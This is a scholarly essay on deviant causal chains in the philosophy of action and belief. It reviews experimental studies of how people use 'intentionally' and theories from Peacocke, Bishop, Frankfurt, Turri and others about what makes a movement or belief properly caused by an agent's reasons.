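Sousa and colleagues made the route from action to result stranger step by step. They recruited 310 people in the United States through online advertisements and gave each person one of ten short stories. Four people gave incomplete answers, leaving 306, about thirty per story. In half of the stories, Sam shoots at a vase that his neighbour inherited and loves, because he wants to upset the neighbour. In the other half, Fred shoots at a vase in a field because he has to break it to win a game. Neither man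 is skilled with a rifle, and in every story the shot goes wild and the bullet bounces off a rock. The vase then breaks through one of five chains of events. In the shortest, the bullet hits the vase. In the longest, it hits a car, which crashes into a post, and the falling post sets off a series of accidents involving a branch, a log, a mousetrap and a squirrel. A boy who has been chasing the squirrel then throws the vase at it.

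Participants rated how much blame or credit the man deserved, whether it sounded right to say that he broke the vase, and whether it sounded right to say that he broke it intentionally. The scales ran from 0 to 6. These are the averages that Sousa and colleagues report:

| What finally broke the vase | Sam: blame | Sam: broke it | Sam: intentionally | Fred: credit | Fred: broke it | Fred: intentionally |
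|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bullet | 5.87 | 5.77 | 5.71 | 3.93 | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| A branch, after a car crash | 5.89 | 4.43 | 5.14 | 3.06 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| A startled squirrel | 5.23 | 4.30 | 4.67 | 2.59 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| A dog chasing the squirrel | 5.10 | 3.52 | 4.26 | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| A boy throwing it | 4.73 | 2.53 | 2.80 | 2.55 | 1.72 | 1.93 |

Stranger routes lowered all the ratings, but Sam's stayed surprisingly high. Even when a dog knocked the vase over at the end of a long series of accidents, people on average leaned towards saying that Sam broke it intentionally. Davidson's killer is also a wrongdoer who succeeds with the help of animals, after his shot goes wide. Participants in this study weren't asked about his case, but their ratings give some reason to doubt that most people would share the philosophers' verdict.

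The researchers explain the gap between Sam and Fred by proposing that "intentionally" has two meanings. In the first sense, people do something intentionally if they intended to do it and did it. The second sense also requires events to follow their plan. Wrongdoing draws attention to what someone intended, so more people use the first sense for Sam. Participants' written reasons fit this proposal. One wrote of Sam, "He intended to break the vase and succeeded." Another wrote of Fred, "He didn't mean to break the vase with a ricochet." If this is right, Mele and Moser's condition describes only one of the word's two ordinary uses.

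Sousa and colleagues also concluded that the gap disappears in the story with the boy, because the two men's ratings for "intentionally" no longer differed statistically significantly there. This is weak evidence, because a difference of 0.87 can easily miss significance with about thirty readers per story, and a direct test did not show that the gap varied with the strangeness of the route.

In four of Sam's five stories, people agreed more with "Sam broke the vase intentionally" than with "Sam broke the vase", even though nobody can break a vase intentionally without breaking it. Some of them may have taken the longer sentence to mean that Sam intended the vase to break. People also disagreed with each other more than the averages suggest. Fred's average rating of 3.00 for the branch is the midpoint of the scale, but the answers were so spread out (a standard deviation of 2.40, where the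 maximum is about 3) that many people must have answered near the ends.

### Wanting as a cause

Quillien and German think one meaning is enough. On their account, people judge that someone did something intentionally to the extent that it happened because of how much the person wanted it. To rule out deviant cases, they add that the wanting must work in the way common sense expects, by affecting what the person decides to do. If a king's advisers read his wishes from a brain sensor and build the bridge he wants without asking him, his desire caused the bridge to be built, but he did not build it intentionally.

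Their account relies mainly on the idea that people treat causes as stronger or weaker. A forest fire needs oxygen as well as lightning, but people name the lightning as the cause. Quillien and German explain this by supposing that people imagine other ways events could have gone and notice how reliably a possible cause and the outcome occur together. In most imagined versions of the pigs case, the killer wants his victim dead, fires and misses, and the victim lives. The killer's desire is therefore a weak cause of the death, although the death would not have happened without it.

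In their study of a deviant case, 201 people read about Alice, who is driving to a shop to buy a gun so that she can kill Bob. In one version, she recognizes Bob crossing the road and accelerates into him. In the other, she brakes for a pedestrian she does not recognize but hits him anyway, and he turns out to be Bob. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that Alice killed Bob intentionally fell from 6.78 in the first version to 2.76 in the second, and agreement that her desire to kill him caused his death fell from 6.17 to 3.48. The two judgments moved together, as the account predicts. But the versions differ in more than the causal route, because Alice is not trying to kill anyone when she brakes. This may also be why she gets low ratings and Sam, who was shooting at the vase, gets high ones.

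Quillien and German also used Joshua Knobe's story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, knowing that it will affect the environment and saying that he does not care. Among 198 people, agreement that he intentionally harmed the environment averaged 7.26 on a scale from 1 to 9. When the programme helped the environment instead, agreement that he intentionally helped it averaged 3.06. Ratings of whether his indifference caused the result were also higher for the harm (7.23) than for the help (4.42). The harm was a side effect he foresaw, not a means to the profits he wanted. As the word is ordinarily used, then, people can do something "intentionally" without having planned it.

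Quillien's later paper tests the account on cases of luck, again with ratings from 1 to 7. In the first study, 198 people each read four stories in which a rifleman, either an expert or a novice whose shot goes wild, hits either a bull's-eye or his aunt. Skill raised the average rating for "intentionally" from 5.19 to 6.65, and the average rating for whether the result happened because he wanted it from 5.35 to 6.56. For both ratings, skill made less difference when the target was the aunt.

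The second study, with 673 people, included a case that is hard for plan-matching to explain. Joan wants to kill Bill, who is on path eight. She pulls a lever that fires an arrow down one of ten paths at random, and the arrow goes down path eight and kills him. People who rated whether Joan killed Bill intentionally gave an average of 6.01, while those who rated whether she intentionally made the arrow go down path eight gave 2.62, although both events were part of her plan and happened as planned. The causal ratings showed the same split, at 5.39 and 2.68. Quillien's explanation is that Bill would have lived if Joan had not wanted him dead, whereas she might have pulled the same lever if she had wanted a different path. A harmless story about a game show fit this explanation less well. People rated winning the car as slightly more intentional than drawing the ball that won it, but they saw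 no difference in what the contestant's wishes had caused.

In the third study, Liz wants a green gumball, presses a button marked G and gets one. The button normally draws from a container of mostly green gumballs, but in some versions the machine draws by mistake from the mostly purple container. Quillien also varied whether Liz knew what the button did. Among the 142 people he kept in the analysis, the mix-up lowered the average rating for "intentionally" from 4.65 to 3.14, and the drop was larger when Liz knew how the machine worked. Quillien predicted this pattern and notes that two rival accounts, one based on knowing how to get the result and the other on raising its probability, do not predict it. He does not test plan-matching, which makes the same prediction as his account. The mix-up departs from Liz's plan if she knows what the button does, because her plan then involves the green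 container, but not if she presses a button at random.

### What the ratings can settle

These studies are good evidence about how people use the word "intentionally". People consider how a desire led to its result as well as what the agent had in mind, and moral judgments affect their answers. Across the twelve conditions of Quillien's three studies, average ratings for "intentionally" and for "because she wanted to" were almost perfectly correlated (0.98).

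That correlation does not show which judgment comes first. People might decide that Joan killed Bill intentionally and conclude from this that he died because she wanted him to. Quillien acknowledges that his evidence is mostly correlational. He also estimates that what people think about causes explains roughly half of the difference luck makes to their ratings.

The word "because" raises a further problem, since a philosopher who thinks we explain actions by their goals rather than their causes would also accept that Bill died because Joan wanted him dead. When Quillien and German asked about Alice, they used "caused" for half of their participants and "because" for the other half, and the wording made no difference. This suggests that people do not separate the two ideas when they answer, but it cannot show that philosophers would be wrong to separate them.

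Ratings also cannot show whether anyone can define acting intentionally in causal terms without circularity. Quillien and German do not claim to have done this. They say they are describing the everyday concept, which is easier because they need only find out which causal routes common sense accepts. But their limit for deviance depends on which routes those are, and this is hardest to say in cases of primary deviance. In one of Quillien's examples, a rifleman wants so badly to hit the target that his finger twitches on the trigger before he has properly aimed, and the bullet hits the centre. Quillien suggests that people deny he did it intentionally because his desire did not work in the typical way. It is harder to exclude a case in which a man has already decided to fire and the decision makes his finger twitch. His desire did affect what he decided to do, so the account still has to explain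 why a twitch is the wrong way for a decision to move a finger.

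## The arm moved by a neurophysiologist: sensitivity to what the agent intends

A decision that makes a finger twitch may cause the movement in the wrong way, because the twitch would have been the same whatever the details of the decision. In ordinary action, a slightly different intention leads to a slightly different movement. But if the rifleman had decided to squeeze the trigger slowly, his finger would still have jerked. Likewise, if Davidson's climber had intended to let the rope out gradually, his nervousness would have loosened his grip just as suddenly.

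Ordinary action also varies with the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the nervous climber would not open his hand differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, and would not stop if he realized that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. Someone letting go on purpose would adjust to both. Sensitivity conditions mainly concern changes in what the agent intends, while changes in circumstances matter more to the idea of guidance.

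### Differential explanation

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke tried to make the idea of sensitivity exact in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). He called the connection he had in mind differential explanation. Magill quotes his definition, which comes to this when we apply it to an intention and a movement:

*An intention differentially explains a movement if (1) what the agent intends is a non-redundant part of the explanation of the movement, and (2) the laws used in the explanation contain a function that fixes what the movement is like, given what the agent intends.*

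Suppose a woman's muscles are a little weak, so when she intends to raise her arm to a certain angle from her side, it reaches only 90% of that angle. If she intends 50 degrees she gets 45, and if she intends 60 she gets 54. Anyone who knew this law and her intention could calculate the result. Now suppose instead that intending to raise her arm at all makes her so nervous that her arm jerks up to 45 degrees. If she happened to intend 45 degrees, her intention has caused a movement that matches it exactly. But the angle she intended plays no part in explaining the movement, since the explanation would be the same if she had intended 20 degrees or 70. Peacocke's condition therefore allows the weak movement and excludes the jerk, although the jerk came closer to what she intended.

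The condition also works when no psychological state intervenes. David Pears imagined a gunman who does not know that a nerve in his trigger finger is severed. When his brain sends the signal to pull the trigger, the signal attracts lightning, which sets off a new impulse beyond the cut, and his finger moves as he intended. Presumably the lightning would have jolted his finger the same way whatever movement he had intended.

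One objection is that nervousness also depends on what people intend. Di Nucci raises it in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* against Markus Schlosser's requirement that mental states cause movements in virtue of their content. The climber grew nervous because he intended to let go. An intention to have a drink after the climb would, if anything, have calmed him. The objection is even stronger if we consider only two intentions, to let go and to hold on. The nervous climber then passes the test, because his hand opens if he intends to open it and stays closed if he intends to keep it closed. He fails only when we consider finer differences, such as how fast he means to open it. A sensitivity condition therefore has to be fine-grained, and it is least useful for movements that allow little variation, such as blinks.

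Magill objects that someone's nerves might make her body do exactly the opposite of what she intends, and her intentions would still differentially explain her movements. Suppose 0 degrees is an arm hanging down, 180 is an arm pointing straight up, and *a* = 180 − *i*, where *i* is the angle she intends and *a* is the angle she gets. If she intends 30 degrees, she gets 150. Her arm goes where she intends only when she intends 90, and then only by luck. Magill adds that a stronger version of Peacocke's definition has the same problem. The natural remedy is to require sensitivity in the full sense, where the function returns roughly the angle she intended across a range of intentions, so that her behaviour would have varied to match them.

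That requirement may be too strict. Suppose a woman with a damaged shoulder can raise her arm smoothly to 90 degrees but has a spasm whenever she intends any other angle. When she intends 90 and her arm rises smoothly, she seems to have raised it. A defender of the requirement can answer that the spasm would have been a different process from the one that actually raised her arm, and that only the actual process has to be sensitive. Peacocke reasons similarly about someone whose movements generally match her intentions only because a substance that happens to be in her brain keeps the signals to her muscles from getting scrambled. He thinks she can act intentionally while the substance is there. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on what we count as the same process.

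Peacocke also thought that a movement can be intentional relative to one intention and not relative to another. He imagines being Freud's servant and planning on Monday to break his master's vase on Wednesday, knowing that he will be so nervous when he picks it up that he will drop it. He forgets about the nervousness but still intends to break the vase in the normal way. On Wednesday he picks it up and drops it out of nervousness. Peacocke says that loosening his grip was intentional relative to Monday's intention but not relative to Wednesday's. Magill replies that the servant intended on Monday for his grip to loosen, but that the loosening was not an action. Magill's description seems better, because someone who arranges for a friend to push him downstairs falls as he planned, but his fall is not an action.

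### A second person in the chain

Peacocke found a harder case for his own condition. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from the state of her brain and decides to produce the nerve impulses that will carry them out. If the patient intends to raise her arm to 60 degrees rather than 50, it rises to 60. Her arm is more sensitive to her intentions than the weak arm was, but Peacocke denies that she raises it. Following Pears, he thinks that an agent must originate her actions. He therefore added a requirement that the route from intention to movement not run through another person's intentions.

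*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this exclusion arbitrary because causal theorists accept chains that run through nerves and wires. They therefore need to explain what is wrong with a chain that runs through a person.

John Bishop thought the exclusion was also too broad. In *Natural Agency* (1989), he describes a patient who can move only with a prosthetic device that is partly outside her skull. When some wires break, an assistant holds the ends together until someone can solder them. The patient's movements now depend on the assistant's intentional action, but she still seems to be the one who makes them. Bishop therefore excludes only second agents who pre-empt or block the first agent's direct control of her body. The neurophysiologist is such an agent because he alone decides how his patient's arm moves, even if he always chooses to match her intentions.

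Magill answers that Peacocke's exclusion does not apply to the assistant. The patient's movements depend on the assistant's intention to hold the wires, but the route from the patient's brain to her arm runs through the wires, not that intention. Magill also imagines an intervener who installs a switch in the circuit and sometimes uses it to censor the patient's actions. The movements he permits are still her actions, just as people can act when someone removes their restraints.

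This seems right, and it suggests that Bishop misidentified the trouble with the neurophysiologist. The power to prevent a movement cannot be what matters, since the assistant also has it (he could let go of the wires), and so does the censor (who could open the switch). Unlike the assistant, the neurophysiologist has to find out whether the patient intends to wave or scratch her nose, and then form his own intention to produce that movement.

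Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, extends the exclusion to machines. Suppose a neurosurgeon implants a device that carries out the patient's intentions only when they agree with the surgeon's own. No one else does anything when her arm moves, but Buckareff holds that she still does not act, because the device carries out the surgeon's intentions by proxy. This verdict is hard to reconcile with the censor's switch, since the device seems to be an automatic censor that passes on approved intentions and blocks the rest. Besides, every prosthetic arm carries out its maker's intention that the patient should be able to move.

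Buckareff applies the same idea to a case from the free will debate. In Derk Pereboom's story, neuroscientists press a button just before Professor Plum starts to deliberate, which makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to kill Ms White. Pereboom means Plum to be acting intentionally but not freely, while Buckareff denies that he is acting intentionally. As it stands, Peacocke's exclusion does not support Buckareff's claim, because it covers only the route from intention to movement, and the neuroscientists intervene before Plum has decided.

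### Where the feedback goes

Bishop explained the loss of control in terms of feedback. Most actions take time, and the agent adjusts them as she goes, using information about the position of her body. If the neurophysiologist is steering the patient's arm, this information goes to him and not to her. Bishop's full definition covers basic intentional actions, which are things a person does without doing them by doing something else, such as raising an arm:

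*Someone performs a basic intentional action if and only if (1) she has a basic intention to do it; (2) this intention causes behaviour of the right type through a mechanism that satisfies the sensitivity condition; and (3) if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal goes back to her own central mental processes, if it goes to anyone's.*

Bishop called this the "Final Breakthrough". *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* disputes that with two variations on the story. In the first, the neurophysiologist passes the information about the arm on to the patient. If a person can carry signals from her brain to her arm, there seems to be no reason he could not carry them back. Both of them then receive the feedback, so it no longer distinguishes the neurophysiologist from the assistant, who could also carry signals both ways.

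In the other variation, mirrors and fake images show the patient what looks like her arm. She uses what she sees to control her movement, and the movement matches her intention only by accident. Bishop could require that the information come from the movement itself. But he would then have to say when information comes from a movement in the right way, and the problem of deviance would return in the causal chain from the arm to the patient's awareness of it.

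Magill has a simpler counterexample. Suppose the neurophysiologist detects an intention to blink and triggers the blink. A blink happens too quickly for feedback to guide it, so the third condition doesn't rule out this case, and Bishop has to say that the patient blinked intentionally. This is the most damaging of the three objections because it uses only the equipment in Peacocke's story.

Scott Sehon, who explains actions by their goals and not their causes, would reject the verdict Peacocke and Bishop wanted, that the patient does not act. Barry reports Sehon's example of benevolent Martians who always make a man called Norm intend and do what suits Norm's own goals. Sehon thinks Norm's agency is still intact. If he is right, the patient may be acting too, and a causal theorist who adds a clause to exclude her case may be excluding a real action.

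Barry replies that Norm's goals do not cause his behaviour, because the Martians' wish to help him does. That cannot be quite right, since the Martians could hardly suit his movements to his goals if his goals did not influence what they do. Barry's better reply is that control requires at least the ability to adjust one's behaviour when things go wrong, and if Norm stumbles, the Martians seem to be the ones who catch him. A causal theorist could also agree with Sehon and drop the exclusion. An intervener who makes no difference to the outcome would then be what Magill calls a rather pointless prosthetic device. But this means accepting that the patient raises her arm when a stranger has decided that it should go up, and *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* holds that strong intuitions count against that.

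### Guidance while the movement happens

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it happens, whatever came before it. *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (Aguilar 2020) sets out Frankfurt's objections to causal theories. Causal theorists distinguish actions from other movements by the earlier states that caused them. Those states may be over by the time the movement begins, which leaves a gap that a deviant chain can fill. During an action, by contrast, the agent is "necessarily in touch with the movements of his body". Frankfurt also thought causal theorists misdescribe what agents know. If earlier causes make something an action, a person in the middle of acting can know that she is acting only by knowing how her movement came about. But she seems to know it from what is happening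 now.

Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when its course is subject to adjustments that make up for interference. Purposive behaviour is not always the agent's action. Pupils widen as the light fades, but a local process in the body guides them, not the person. Frankfurt therefore thought we must explain both what guided behaviour is and when the guidance belongs to the agent. Aguilar mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand seems to guide complex movements that she does not regard as hers.

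An agent can guide a movement without ever correcting it. Frankfurt's example is a driver who coasts downhill and never touches the wheel or the brake, because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is still guiding the car if he is prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively.

Causal theorists can also add guidance to their theory. Kieran Setiya says that in basic action the agent's desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The nervous climber's desire loosens his grip but does not guide his hand as it opens. Adding guidance answers Frankfurt's objection about time, because a cause can keep operating while its effect unfolds. But it does not explain what makes a desire guide a movement rather than merely keep it going.

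Di Nucci would keep control and give up the causal definition of action. He argues that we find deviant cases convincing only because the agent lacks control. The climber cannot control his grip, and Davidson's killer cannot control the pigs. If action requires control, having the right mental causes is not enough to make something an action. Di Nucci admits that this does not refute causal theorists outright, since they might explain control in causal terms, but he thinks their attempts have failed.

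One of Di Nucci's examples resembles Peacocke's, except that the intervention happens outside the agent's body. Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned and kills her, but only because an invisible superhero takes over halfway and steers it. Di Nucci says Ian did not kill her, because he did not control the bullet. If the superhero was ready to steer the bullet but did not need to, Di Nucci is willing to say that both of them had control and both killed her intentionally. But if two people can control the same event, the neurophysiologist's control of the arm does not by itself show that the patient lacks control.

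Alfred Mele replied to Frankfurt that the driver coasts because he wants or intends to, which sounds like a causal explanation. Di Nucci answers that the driver may intend only to get home, and let the car coast because coasting does not interfere with that. Not intending to stop coasting is different from intending to coast. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions, where she argues that a bystander who lets a child drown fails to jump in because he did not form an intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention not to.

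These arguments may show that the driver needs no intention specifically about coasting, but not that he could guide the car without mental states that affect what he does. If a tree has fallen across the road, he brakes because he sees it and wants to get home safely. Di Nucci grants that intervening may require an intention to get home, and that mental states may have a causal role in agency. But he rejects the claim that states with the right specific content, acting as causes, are necessary and sufficient for intentional action. He therefore agrees with causal theorists more than the proposal to give up on their theory suggests.

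Control by itself also cannot meet Davidson's Challenge. Suppose a driver wants both to save fuel and to keep the engine quiet for a sleeping baby, but coasts only for the baby's sake. His readiness to brake or steer might be the same if he were coasting only to save fuel. His control of the car makes the coasting something he does, but it does not determine which of his reasons he does it for.

Guidance does not settle Peacocke's case either. If the patient changes her mind halfway, the neurophysiologist changes the course of her arm. So she is prepared to intervene, and can do so effectively as long as he keeps to his policy. By the test Frankfurt applies to the driver, she is guiding her arm. Anyone who denies this would have to explain why a driver can guide a car through a steering column but the patient cannot guide her arm through a neurophysiologist.

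### Attention and motor intentions

Some philosophers have tried to explain control by describing the psychological mechanisms behind it. Wu argues in *Experts and Deviants* that theories of action have failed to explain control because they leave out attention. At any moment, a person could respond to many things in many ways, and to act she has to connect one thing with one response. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem. Attention solves it because, as Wu describes it in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, attention is the mind's selection of a target to guide a response.

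On this kind of account, a climber who lets go on purpose attends to the rope because of what he intends, and what he sees and feels guides his fingers. The nervous climber's state of mind frightens him, but it does not select anything to guide his hand as it opens. Wu wants the same account to explain distraction and skill, which would make deviance one of several ways control can fail.

In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Henry presents Wu with a dilemma. If attending is an action, it requires a further act of attention, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent seems to have no part in what she does. A causal theorist could reply that attention need not be either, since an intention might direct it without a further action. That would suit a theory that explains actions in terms of things that are not actions. But the intention would have to direct attention in the right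 way. In a deviant case, the climber's horror at what he intends might fix his attention on the rope and so help to open his hand.

Elisabeth Pacherie's 2008 model, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) revisit in *Intentions*, distinguishes distal, proximal and motor intentions. Motor intentions, the lowest of the three levels, control the details of a movement, such as how far each finger opens. The model suggests that the climber's case is deviant because his hand opened without a motor intention to open it. But the higher intention still has to produce the right motor intention, and how it does so is the interface problem.

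*Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* compares four solutions to that problem. Mylopoulos and Pacherie rely on motor schemas, stored outlines of types of movement such as grasping. An intention can call up a schema, and the motor system then fills in the details. Joshua Shepherd proposes that a single intention has both kinds of content, one that we can state in a sentence and one that specifies movement, so nothing further is needed to connect them. Either solution would make it clearer how intending a different angle leads to a different movement, and so would fill in part of the mechanism behind Peacocke's function. Neither settles whether the movement is intentional when a neurophysiologist supplies part of that mechanism.

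Shepherd also connects control with repeatable success. A person has control over her arm to the extent that she could repeatedly get it to do what she intends in varied circumstances. On this view, a causal chain is not deviant if it draws on whatever gives her this ability. Nervousness may open the climber's hand at the right moment once, but he could not rely on it to carry out his intentions. The patient, however, succeeds every time as long as the neurophysiologist cooperates. Whether she has control depends on whether we treat his cooperation as part of her circumstances, like the substance that keeps nerve signals from getting scrambled, or as someone else's doing.

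### Causes that are too specific

McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, suggests that the fault lies in the causal claims themselves. He relies on Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that nothing more general would have been enough for the effect and nothing more specific was required. For example, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red things, pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would be misleading to say that she pecked because it was scarlet, since crimson would have worked too, or because it was coloured, since blue would not have worked. The proportional cause is that it was red.

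McDonnell applies this to the climber by asking what made him nervous. It was the thought of deliberately harming someone, surely not the thought of ropes or grips as such, and any similar thought would have had the same effect. The proportional cause of his nervousness is therefore this more general thought, which does not match the loosening of his grip closely enough to provide a counterexample. This also explains why Di Nucci's objection is partly right, since the climber's nervousness did depend on what he had in mind, though only on part of it.

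The proposal also covers perception. Peacocke describes a man on a hallucinogen who is standing among redwoods. Their scent makes him hallucinate redwoods, and the image happens to match the trees around him exactly. He does not see the trees, and McDonnell's explanation is that many other arrangements of trees, or even a synthetic scent, would have produced the same image.

Many ordinary causal claims are not proportional. For example, we say that hemlock killed Socrates, although other poisons would have killed him too. McDonnell leaves open whether such claims are false or just less informative than they could be. He thinks a causal theorist can avoid the question by adding a requirement that the causal connections in an action be proportional.

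But a deviant chain can be proportional. Suppose the climber once saw a rope slip through a friend's hand, and now nothing makes him nervous except the thought of loosening his own grip on a rope, not even the thought of harming someone in another way. That thought is the proportional cause of his nervousness, but his hand still opens by accident. McDonnell could reply that, at the next step in the chain, nervousness from any other source would also have opened his hand. But the same is true of ordinary actions, since the neurophysiologist's case shows that the same nerve impulses from any other source would also have moved the arm. The neurophysiologist's interventions are fully proportional too, because a different intention in the agent would have led him to produce different impulses.

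Proportionality may also exclude too much. Larry went to Gus the Barber for a haircut, but he would also have gone if he had wanted anything else Gus sells strongly enough. His desire for a haircut is therefore too specific to be the proportional cause of his trip. McDonnell could reply that the effect needs a fuller description. Larry also sat down in the barber's chair, which he would not have done if he had come for a cream soda. This is a good answer where a person's reason affects the details of his behaviour. But if Gus had closed early that day, Larry would still have gone there for a haircut, and his walk might have been no different if he had gone for the soda.

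## The spilled tea: being caused to believe and believing for a reason

The cases so far all end in a movement or its results. A case in the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga's *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993) ends in a belief, which suggests that deviance is not just a problem about how minds control bodies. A man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. This rattles him so much he drops his tea and scalds his leg, and he comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it is not his reason for it. He holds that belief because he can feel the pain.

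The basing relation connects a belief to the reason for which someone holds it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, deviant chains are the most common objection to causal accounts of this relation. Basing matters because someone can have excellent reasons for a belief and still hold it for a bad reason. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has followed a whole trial and has impeccable evidence of the defendant's guilt, but believes he is guilty only because a coin she flipped came up heads.

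The climber's wish gave him a reason to let go, but seeing Sylvia gives the man in the tea case no reason to think that his leg hurts. Requiring the cause to support the belief would therefore exclude this case, but not a slightly different one. Suppose the man knows that he nearly always scalds his leg when Sylvia appears, and this knowledge is what rattles him. Her arrival is now good evidence that his leg will soon hurt. But it still causes his belief that his leg hurts only by making him spill the tea, and he still holds that belief because he feels the pain.

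### Whether the reason must be a cause

Davidson's argument about Larry's haircut also applies to belief. In another of Turri's examples, Martin believes that there is water under the surface of Mars and that conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe. He judges each to be good evidence that life exists elsewhere. But months on the academic job market have so exhausted him that the first judgement has no effect, and he bases his belief in life elsewhere only on the abundance of conditions for it. His judgements cannot explain why he uses one piece of evidence and not the other, since he judges both to be good. Turri concludes that a reason on which a belief is based must cause or sustain that belief.

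Keith Lehrer disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his case. A superstitious lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that his client did not commit the last of eight murders. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it. Like everyone else, he badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, so the argument could not convince him without the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, and the lawyer does seem, like the juror with the coin, to have a good reason for his belief but not to believe for that reason.

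If reasons must cause the beliefs based on them, one way to rule out deviant causal chains is to require a shorter chain. Kevin McCain holds that people base beliefs only on direct causes, which would make a difference to the belief even if we held every other relevant event fixed. Seeing Sylvia is not a direct cause, since the man would believe that his leg hurt if he felt the same pain without having seen her. But suppose Sally infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*. On McCain's account, she does not base her belief in *t* on *p*, although her argument started from *p*. McCain replies that her belief in *t* still depends on *p*.

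Even when one belief directly causes another, the first may not be the reason for the second. Turri describes a man called Wilt whose belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, through a random malfunction in his brain. No other mental state comes between the two beliefs, and the causal chain stays inside his head, but his belief about the lettuce is not his reason for believing that the Patriots will win twelve games.

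Ru Ye proposes instead that a reason must cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This condition excludes Plantinga's original case, but not the case of the man who knows his own history with Sylvia. Her arrival causes his belief about his leg because he takes it as a sign that he will hurt himself, and taking it that way makes him spill the tea.

### Fragile glasses

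Turri's own solution starts with objects that have no reasons. When a fragile glass breaks on being struck, its breaking manifests its fragility. Now suppose a bystander hates to see delicate things knocked about. He sees someone strike the glass and smashes it with a hammer before it can crack. The glass was struck, and it broke because it was fragile, since the bystander would have left a steel cup alone. But its breaking did not manifest its fragility. Blake-Turner, in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, discusses a similar case from Ernest Sosa, in which a demon zaps a vase as it hits the floor.

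A fragile thing cannot be defined simply as one that would break if struck. David Lewis says in *Finkish Dispositions* that C. B. Martin decisively refuted definitions of this kind. They fail, for example, if the bystander stands ready to smash a steel cup as soon as anyone strikes it. The cup would then break if struck, but it would not be fragile. Dispositional accounts therefore differ from simple sensitivity conditions, because whether something manifests a disposition depends on the process that actually occurs, and not only on what would have happened in other circumstances.

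Turri's account of basing is roughly this:

*R is among a person's reasons for believing Q if and only if R's causing the belief manifests at least some of her cognitive traits.*

A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming or keeping beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what people say, or inferring *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Bad habits count too, because people can believe things for bad reasons.

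The man with the tea manifests one such trait, since he believes he is in pain when he feels pain. But Turri requires the whole connection between reason and belief to manifest a trait, not just one link in it. Plantinga's man has no habit of concluding from Sylvia's presence that his leg hurts. The man who knows his history with her may have that habit, but his nerves act before he can draw the conclusion, much as the bystander acts before the glass can crack.

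### Desires and the force of reasons

The philosopher John Hyman applied the idea to desires in *Desires, Dispositions and Deviant Causal Chains* (2013) and in a later book. He holds that desires are dispositions, and that acting on a desire is a special case of manifesting a disposition. Schroeder (2019), in *Reasons, Causes, Desires, and Dispositions*, quotes Hyman's comparison with a driver who takes a sleeping drug, becomes drowsy, crashes and is knocked unconscious. The drug caused him to lose consciousness, but not in the way sleeping drugs normally do. Hyman thinks a causalist need not say how to exclude such cases, because the drug, like the climber's desire, is a cause either way.

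Schroeder replies that nobody doubted this, and that the question is whether "he did it because he wanted to" means only that the desire caused the action. He also doubts that a passing desire is a disposition. Dispositions, on his view, explain an action by showing that it belongs to a pattern, so calling a stingy man momentarily generous when he gives a beggar £50 explains nothing. This would be true if the gift were the desire's only manifestation, but a desire that lasts two minutes can also explain why he crosses the road, and why he borrows the money when he finds his wallet empty. Similarly, a chocolate bar fresh from the freezer is brittle only briefly, but its brittleness still explains why it snaps.

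A further objection concerns self-knowledge. Schroeder describes a man who buys a bicycle and wants to go on weekend tours, support the local shop and look sporting to the neighbours. He may honestly name the tours as his reason, but he cannot observe which desire caused the purchase, or how. Schroeder concludes that a causal account would make the idea of a person's reason useless in practice. This goes too far, because people do wonder whether the respectable reason they gave was their real one, and that doubt makes sense only if a sincere answer can be wrong. But the objection does show that Hyman's account gives us no way to find out which reason was the real one.

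Two other proposals specify which feature of a reason must produce the effect. In *The normative force of reasoning*, Wedgwood (2006) treats reasoning as a causal process with its own problem of deviant chains. Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, summarize his solution as requiring that a mental state cause a belief in virtue of making that belief rational. In *Mental causation*, Brewer (1995) makes a similar proposal about action, which he calls "compulsion by reason". The climber's belief and desire cause her to let go, but not because they give her a reason to do so. To act for a reason, she must be moved by it because she grasps its rational force.

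This explains the original case well. But suppose the very strength of her reason horrifies the climber. A poor reason for dropping her partner would not have frightened her, but she sees that this one is compelling, and her hand opens in terror. She has grasped the reason's rational force, and that force has helped to open her hand, but she has not let go intentionally. Brewer could answer that a reason must compel her and not merely frighten her. That is surely what he means, but he would still need to explain the difference. The dispositional account helps here, because her hand opens through a tendency to panic and not a tendency to do what she has reason to do.

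### Whether "manifest" just means "in the right way"

Blake-Turner considers the worry that we cannot distinguish manifesting a disposition from merely behaving in accordance with it unless we have already solved the problem of deviance. Turri accepts that he leaves manifestation undefined, but answers that we understand it well from everyday cases and that it is useful to learn that believing for a reason belongs to a wider pattern.

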